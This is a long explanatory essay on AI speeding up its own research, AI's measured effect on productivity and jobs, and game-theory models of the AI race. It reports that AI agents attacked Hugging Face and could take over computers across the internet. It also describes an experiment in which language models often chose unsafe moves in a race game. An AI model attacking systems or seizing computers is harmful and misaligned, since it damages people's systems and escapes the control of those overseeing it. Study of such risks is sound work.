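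Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's estimate, but the 2025 trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. Cotra also works for METR, though not on this assessment. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company reaches this threshold if it observes *or expects* overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it had before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

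Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the effect of AI on its research as large but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and an acknowledgment that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

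On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore a forecast by a company with unusually good information, and adds little to METR's evidence that research has already doubled in speed. Cotra thinks METR's assessment contained enough observed evidence to show that the threshold had been met.

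### When a speed-up sustains itself

Economists model the loop with two opposing effects. More research effort produces more ideas, but each idea makes the next one harder to find. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *R* is research effort, then

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The exponent λ is below 1 if extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is larger when new ideas become harder to find more quickly. The returns parameter *r*, equal to λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research input doubles. If λ is 1, research input means all the effort spent so far, and efficiency is proportional to that total raised to the power *r*.

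Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1.4, doubling the total research done so far makes software 2^1.4, or 2.64, times as efficient. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but there are 2.64 times as many researchers to do it, so it takes 2/2.64, or 0.76, times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about a month.

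If *r* is 0.7, the same doubling makes software only 1.62 times as efficient. The next doubling then takes 2/1.62, or 1.23, times as long, and the tenth takes six and a half years. Software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The pace stays constant only if *r* is exactly 1.

Published estimates of *r* fall both above and below 1. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes earlier estimates as inconclusive but high enough to make runaway growth plausible.

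Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives

*r* ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate covering all stages of training suggests, *r* would rise to 2.1. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold growth for pretraining at the largest scale, would lower it to 0.83. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year recently, which would lower *r*, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The available data cannot establish whether *r* is above or below 1.

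AI does not yet do all the research, so a high value of *r* would not be enough to sustain the loop, which also depends on how much a better model raises researchers' productivity. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if those points double research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point. They estimate the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9 per cent per point, so each doubling of efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive.

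The calculation depends partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and it does not use METR's assessment because it dates from September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect has been getting stronger. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that the gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but believe newer systems are approaching it.

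### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company that added millions of copies of a model might still discover little more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and that most of the rest went to experiments and other development work.

How serious this limit is depends on whether extra thinking can replace some of the experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when two inputs are hard to exchange. If researchers *L* and experimental compute *E* both start at 1 and matter equally, a standard formula for research effort is

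*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows the effect of adding researchers without adding compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(*LE*).

| σ | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times as much | No limit |

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that if σ is below 1, software alone could produce an explosion only if a fixed number of human researchers could also produce one. That is unlikely, since most fields have needed ever more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

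Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' spending, but the result was inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion.

The usual reply is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Developers can already use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss from much smaller models, and AI might improve such predictions or choose experiments more carefully. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. But some improvements, like the change from LSTMs to transformers, save far more compute at large scale than at small, so progress would depend on the supply of chips.

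METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic was adding research compute as its AI improved, so its experience cannot show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compares their results. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

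### Other ways the loop could stall

A training run can take three months or more, which delays the next round of improvement however quickly AI can design it. Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further. Tasks that only people can do, such as deciding which research directions deserve a large budget, could also hold back progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives two conditions for an intelligence explosion: software efficiency has to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the share of work that only people can do has to shrink fast enough. If that share shrinks too slowly, even very cheap AI researchers cannot make up for it.

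AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. The parts it cannot improve would then limit the total gain, much as slow experiments limit progress in biology. Some parts also have limits of their own. For example, code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the remaining parts.

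Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. AI gets quick, clear feedback when it optimises code and training methods, but much other work doesn't provide it. Cunningham and colleagues show that software efficiency could keep accelerating while the abilities that matter to the wider economy improve at an ordinary pace. Such a limited intelligence explosion would transform AI research, but would not by itself cause the explosive economic growth that Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner consider possible.

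## How fast is AI changing the economy?

AI research is a tiny part of the economy, so whether AI is an economic turning point depends on what it does for ordinary work. Americans have adopted AI faster than they adopted electricity or the computer, but its effect on national productivity is still too small to distinguish from the effects of other factors.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024) relies on a standard result called Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper,

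gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Each task counts in proportion to its share of GDP, and productivity here means output from a given amount of labour and capital.

Acemoglu took the inputs from earlier research. AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use it for about 23 per cent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, not language models. Experiments with chatbots and similar tools had found average savings of 27 per cent in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving in total cost is about 14 per cent:

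4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is the total gain over ten years, and an economy growing at 2 per cent a year gains as much in four months. In a passage quoted by the Richmond Fed, Acemoglu concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains".

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from Acemoglu's own list of four ways in which AI could raise productivity. The formula covers two of them, automating tasks and helping people with tasks they still do. It leaves out the other two, improving work that machines already do and creating new tasks and products, as well as any effect on the pace of research.

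### The same sum with figures from 2026

Surveys can now replace some of the forecasts. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, Americans used generative AI in 6.3 per cent of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, saving time equal to 2.2 per cent of all hours. If the savings came from the assisted work, that work would have taken about 8.5 per cent of hours without AI (6.3 + 2.2), so AI cut the time it took by about 26 per cent (2.2/8.5). The table puts these figures into Acemoglu's formula. The last row only illustrates what a much larger effect would require.

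| Case | Share of tasks | Labour saved | Labour's share of cost | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast for ten years | 4.6% | 27% | 53% | 0.66% |
| Reported use in spring 2026 | 8.5% | 26% | 53% | 1.2% |
| Illustration for the mid-2030s | 30% | 50% | 53% | 8% |

The saving per task is almost exactly what Acemoglu assumed, but the amount of work people use AI for passed the ten-year forecast within two years. A gain of 8 per cent over ten years would add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, somewhat less than the speed-up during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004. For a gain that large, people would have to use AI for three to four times as much work as they do now and save twice as much time on each task.

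The 1.2 per cent figure probably overstates the economy's gain so far. It depends on workers' estimates of the time they saved, and METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. Some people also spend the time they save on breaks instead of more work. On the other hand, AI users tend to earn more than average, so an hour of their time is worth more than the value used in the formula.

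The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also started from Acemoglu's framework, but based its assumed pace of AI adoption on earlier technologies. It projected that AI would raise GDP by about 1.5 per cent by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's figure but still modest.

### How quickly people have taken it up

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet by counting the years from each technology's first mass-market launch, which they took to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. The nearest equivalent for electricity is the share of American homes connected after Edison's first power stations opened in 1882.

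| Technology | Years since launch | Share of Americans using it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 38 | About 35% of homes |
| Personal computer | 3 | 20% of adults |
| Internet | 2 | 20% of adults |
| Generative AI | 2 | 39% of adults |
| Generative AI | 3 | 55% of adults |

The two figures for AI come from VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* and Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025). AI's lead comes mostly from use at home. At work, it has spread only about as fast as the personal computer did.

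The comparison favors AI because people could try ChatGPT on devices they already owned. It also dates the PC's launch to 1981, but hobbyists had been buying personal computers for several years by then. Counting from those earlier purchases would make PC adoption look even slower.

### From trying a tool to reorganising work

Estimates of how many people and firms use AI vary widely with who is surveyed and what they are asked. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) cites a Census Bureau estimate that about 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026, while McKinsey had found 88 per cent a few months earlier. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, in which nearly all firms are small, and McKinsey's respondents come largely from big corporations. Gallup found that half of workers had used AI at work by the end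 of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did with AI. For two out of five tasks, more than a fifth of the workers who did the task used AI for it. For no task did that share exceed 70 per cent. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted from their tasks, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in their jobs used it more.

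People doing nearly identical work differ widely in whether they use AI, so its use could still grow even if the models stop improving. Experienced users also apply AI to more tasks, which suggests that people need to learn to use it only once.

Spending on AI shows how little most firms have reorganised around it. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives, mostly finance chiefs, around the end of 2025. The median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, or about a dollar per working day. More than half of AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training. A company that redesigned its work around AI would probably spend far more, as factory owners did when they rebuilt their plants around electric motors.

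### Productivity in experiments, firms and industries

Experiments on single tasks often find large productivity gains. "Generative AI at Work" (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant helped them solve 15 per cent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues pooled three randomised trials with 4,867 programmers and found that an AI coding assistant helped them complete 26 per cent more tasks. Both studies used models much weaker than today's.

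Whole firms report much smaller gains. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported changes in revenue and employment due to AI that implied a productivity gain of about 0.6 per cent in 2025. They expected gains of about 1.6 per cent at small firms and 2.4 per cent at large ones in 2026. When asked directly about productivity, they thought it had risen by more than their revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because revenue takes time to catch up, but the executives may have been too optimistic. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in several countries, and nine out of ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

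AI speeds up individual tasks more than whole firms because it doesn't speed up every step of the work. If programmers write code 26 per cent faster but the company takes as long as before to test and sell it, sales rise by much less than 26 per cent. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that complementary investments "matter enormously", and that the workers AI is most likely to replace are often not the ones it helps.

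Comparisons between industries are more encouraging, though none of them establishes cause. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found faster productivity growth in industries that used AI more, to a similar degree in Europe and the United States. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) points to unusually fast growth in the sector that includes software. But *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that the gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI had been fairly steady over time, and that industries with many programmers were already improving faster before ChatGPT existed. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's main model linked AI to higher productivity, but the link was less robust under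 different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

### The national figures

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau first estimated 3.6 per cent, and a revision that large is a good reason not to rely on a single quarter. Over a full year, output per hour rose 2.4 per cent. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous twelve years but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

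AI probably accounts for only a small part of the recent pickup in productivity. The share of working hours that AI saves rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That could have added about a third of a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour, if workers had used all the time saved to produce more. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) describes Fed research that attributes much of the pickup to investment and to heavier use of existing equipment and workers.

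AI could be contributing to productivity even if overall growth stays modest. Baily and colleagues point out that the gains from older information technology may be fading, so generative AI may have to replace them before it can raise growth above its usual rate. They expect a noteworthy boost eventually, but think its size and timing are very uncertain. They note that the surge in productivity from computers came about fifty years after the invention of the transistor.

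### Jobs

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, the effect should show up in unemployment. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put the American rate at 4.0 per cent in November, which is low by historical standards, although hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. Goldman also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend, though many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

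Counts of layoffs can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A chief executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, while a company that stops replacing people who leave does not appear in the count. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected AI to reduce American employment by about 500,000 jobs in 2026. This is less than 0.4 per cent of the workforce, but more than twice Goldman's count for three and a half years.

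Slower hiring is most likely to hurt young workers. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that affected a whole firm. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum (2025) found that firms adopting generative AI employed fewer junior staff than other firms, mainly because they hired fewer, not because they dismissed more.

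AI is a plausible cause of this decline, but so are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The evidence is also inconsistent. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's main model, AI is associated with a shift *towards* younger and less educated workers, and Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and employment across industries. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed.

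### Why automating half the work may only double output

The objection that slow steps hold back a science also applies to the whole economy. Suppose a firm surveys buildings, and each survey takes an hour of inspection and an hour of writing. With 100 hours of labour a week, the firm completes 50 surveys. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, a survey takes 1.1 hours and the firm completes about 91. If AI makes the writing instant, the firm completes 100. Output has then only doubled, and no further improvement in writing can raise it, because each survey still takes an hour of inspection.

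The costs shift as well. Writing starts out as half the cost of a survey and falls to 9 per cent when it becomes ten times faster, then to zero. Inspection ends up as the whole cost. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. More generally, when a product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and a share *s* of the original work becomes free, output grows by a factor of

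1 / (1 − *s*)

Automating 90 per cent of the work raises output tenfold, and automating 99 per cent raises it a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes at the end, which is why Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links that limit output. The history of computing supports this. Computers have become millions of times cheaper, yet economic growth has stayed in its usual range because people still had to do the rest of the work.

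Weak links, the tasks that limit total output because AI doesn't speed them up, give more reason to doubt that AI will cause a break in history than to doubt that it will be a turning point for the economy. If AI doubled output over twenty years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, far more than computers ever did.

### The reply from those who expect explosive growth

People who expect explosive growth mostly accept the arithmetic but think the remaining tasks will soon be automated too. In the example, a firm that automated inspection would gain an enormous advantage, since inspection is now its only cost. As AI does more, automating the remaining tasks becomes more valuable, and more AI researchers are available to work on it. Firms can also redesign a product to avoid a slow step, for instance by using a drone to photograph the roof.

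The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, because the same weak-link model can produce a small gain or very rapid growth depending on how quickly machines take over tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites results from Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become visible some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by the blogger Bayesian Investor, reports that growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume.

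The reply is strongest for tasks where difficulty is the only obstacle, since AI has recently mastered many difficult tasks. It is weaker where the law requires a person to take responsibility, or where customers prefer a person, as many do for childcare. Physical work is the largest weak link for now. Robots still struggle with laundry, so they are unlikely to automate construction and nursing within a few years. Explosive growth before 2030 therefore looks improbable.

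### Statistics that would tell the two sides apart

GDP is a poor test for the next few years because both sides can explain ordinary growth until about 2030, and spending on data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone uses them well. Soto and colleagues recommend watching youth unemployment, information-sector layoffs and job openings, and the productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI. The table shows what each side should expect by 2029. The thresholds are approximate, since neither side has agreed to any.

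| Statistic | Latest figure | If change is gradual | If explosive growth is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in US output per hour | 2.4% | Between 1.5% and 3% | Above 4% for several years |
| Working hours saved by AI | 2.2% | Below 5% | Above 10% and accelerating |
| Tasks for which over 70% of workers use AI | None | A few, mostly in software | Many, across most office jobs |
| Productivity gap between industries with high and low AI exposure | Fairly steady | Widens slowly | Widens quickly, then narrows as robots spread |

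Youth unemployment would be harder to interpret, because it could rise under either view if firms used AI for work they once gave to trainees. A more direct test of the weak-link argument is the share of national income that goes to the owners of AI and the machines it runs. If weak links hold growth back, AI's work should become so cheap that this share stays small, while wages rise in the jobs that only people can do. If AI can replace those workers too, the share should keep growing. Labour's share of American business output fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but the decline began long before ChatGPT.

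## Must the race be run, and can it be slowed?

Many people who build advanced AI say they would prefer to go more slowly, but fear that a less careful rival would overtake them. Researchers have used game theory to work out when this reasoning holds. In autumn 2026 the leading companies partly tested it by proposing limits on their own progress.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the simplest model. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. With probability *s* the AI works as intended, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival.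 At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ, the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore holds back as long as

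*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. Doubling the lead instead has the same effect.

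More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent. An exception occurs when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

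Knowing more about teams' capabilities also adds to the danger. If neither of two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster in the same example would be 50 per cent instead of 67. A leader that sees a rival just behind knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team without this information cannot tell whether one more shortcut would win the race. By this reasoning, public rankings that put the top companies a few points apart are a hazard. But nobody can convert those points into a value of Δ, and the model treats the race as a single decision, so teams cannot watch one another and respond.

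### What happens if one side waits

Three newer models disagree about whether a shared danger restrains competitors, mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side waits.

The bleakest comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I* and goes well with probability π. If it goes badly, each player loses *D*. The player who deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

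leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead as soon as *V* exceeds

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

and this threshold doesn't depend on *D*. Deployment is worth its risks only when *V* exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

Suppose *I* is 1, π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and the follower gets nothing. The players race to deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, although it would have to be worth 26.25 to justify the danger. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the upper value would rise to about 251, but the players would still race at 1.25.

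The result is worse if each player believes it is more careful than its rival. A player who thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well, and its rival's a 75 per cent chance, sees an extra benefit of 0.05 × 100 = 5 from leading. That player would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

*D* cancels out only because the model assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway, with the same risk. If a player expected the rival to wait too, holding back would avoid the catastrophe, and *D* would count in full. Tan makes the same point about nuclear weapons, where a country that doesn't attack can preserve the peace. The model is therefore better at describing the end of a race in which restraint has already failed than at showing that restraint must fail.

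*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make it safe. It measures the harm from catastrophe, *C*, in units where a safe victory is worth 1. If *C* is 10, a 15 per cent risk means an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than victory could be worth. If *C* is 2, the expected loss is only 0.3, and a state might accept it to avoid defeat.

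The model has four outcomes, depending on *C*, the gap between the states and the advantage of winning. Both states may race, or both may pause. Each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Or the leader may pause while the trailing state takes the opportunity to race. Pausing becomes more attractive when winning brings less advantage, or when states are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

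Roussel and colleagues argue that rising concern about AI is making a moratorium more plausible, though they concede that the room for one currently seems limited. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which show what scientists and voters fear but not how governments weigh those fears against the risk of losing the race. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

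In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies adjust their speed continuously, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the leading company's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and λ a measure of how dangerous endless racing would be. Then

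- if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not;
- if λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are stable;
- if λ is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half the top speed of AI development, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to 0.9 of that top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a company gives up less growth by slowing to match it. Between the two boundaries, both companies would earn more by holding back together, but each will race if it expects the other to.

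| Model | What happens if one side waits | Effect of a greater shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | The other deploys anyway | None on when players deploy |
| Roussel and colleagues | The other may race or pause | Pausing becomes rational above some cost |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The other can see this and slow down too | Restraint becomes easier to sustain |

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies keep new models private for longer, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model decide only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them. In a continuing contest, information also lets companies catch cheating and respond. Real companies release models every few months, which is closer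 to a continuing contest than to a single decision. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone knows exactly how much capability is safe, and nobody knows that about AI.

### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can test how players behave in a race with fixed rules. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 340 people from an earlier study of the same game. In each round, two companies each choose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. A winner may then lose everything, with a probability equal to its share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

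Each company has a strong temptation to make unsafe moves. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, one unsafe move adds a 6.7 per cent chance of losing everything but can turn a tie into an outright win. If both companies make only unsafe moves, they still tie, and each runs a 60 per cent risk of losing everything.

Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73 to 83 per cent for three Gemini models. People's play also varied far more than the models' did. The analysis found eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 game fitted one of two. The best predictor of a person's next move was what the opponent had just done, which gives some support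 to theories in which rivals respond to each other.

The results also give reason to doubt precise thresholds taken from a model. An evolutionary model of this game predicts unsafe play 98 per cent of the time at medium risk and 2 per cent at high risk, but the original human study found no clear difference between the two. The language models' choices are harder to interpret, because an unsafe move may reflect confusion rather than strategy. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The game also punishes only the winner, so it does not test how players respond to a catastrophe that would affect them all.

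### Arguments for and against racing

Aschenbrenner argues in "Situational Awareness" that the United States and its allies must win the race. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, so a dictatorship that got it first could dominate everyone else. He adds that a comfortable lead would let America slow down at the most dangerous stage. The formula Δ/*e* supports this last point, but Δ is the lead over the nearest rival, which for Anthropic is OpenAI or Google, not a Chinese company. A national lead makes AI safer only if something stops American companies from using it up by racing one another. And if America's effort to win makes China more hostile, the rise in *e* could cancel out the gain in Δ.

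Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it reach superintelligence alone, using cyberattacks if possible and physical attacks on data centres if necessary. States that expected sabotage would have little to gain from rushing ahead, because the first mover could no longer count on the prize. This would weaken the pressure in Tan's model. But deterrence works only if states can detect a rival's attempt in time. Large data centres are easy to see, but a breakthrough in software may leave few traces. An attack on a data centre could also start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

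In "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage, a rival has good reason to attack before it is finished. A system that powerful would also be hard to control, and whoever did control it might escape democratic checks at home. The beliefs that motivate the race are therefore also reasons to avoid it. Roussel and colleagues say this argument treats the race as a problem of trust, in which each state would prefer mutual restraint if it could rely on the other. The argument is persuasive for governments that take loss of control seriously, but a government that thinks control will be easy and victory decisive still has a reason to race.

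Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages people to cut corners and may draw others in. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questions the evidence that China is racing America to superintelligence. China's official emphasis on adoption gives his doubts some support. Talk of a race could matter in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. It explains less about the contest among American companies, which would exist without such talk.

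### The companies propose to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

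Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

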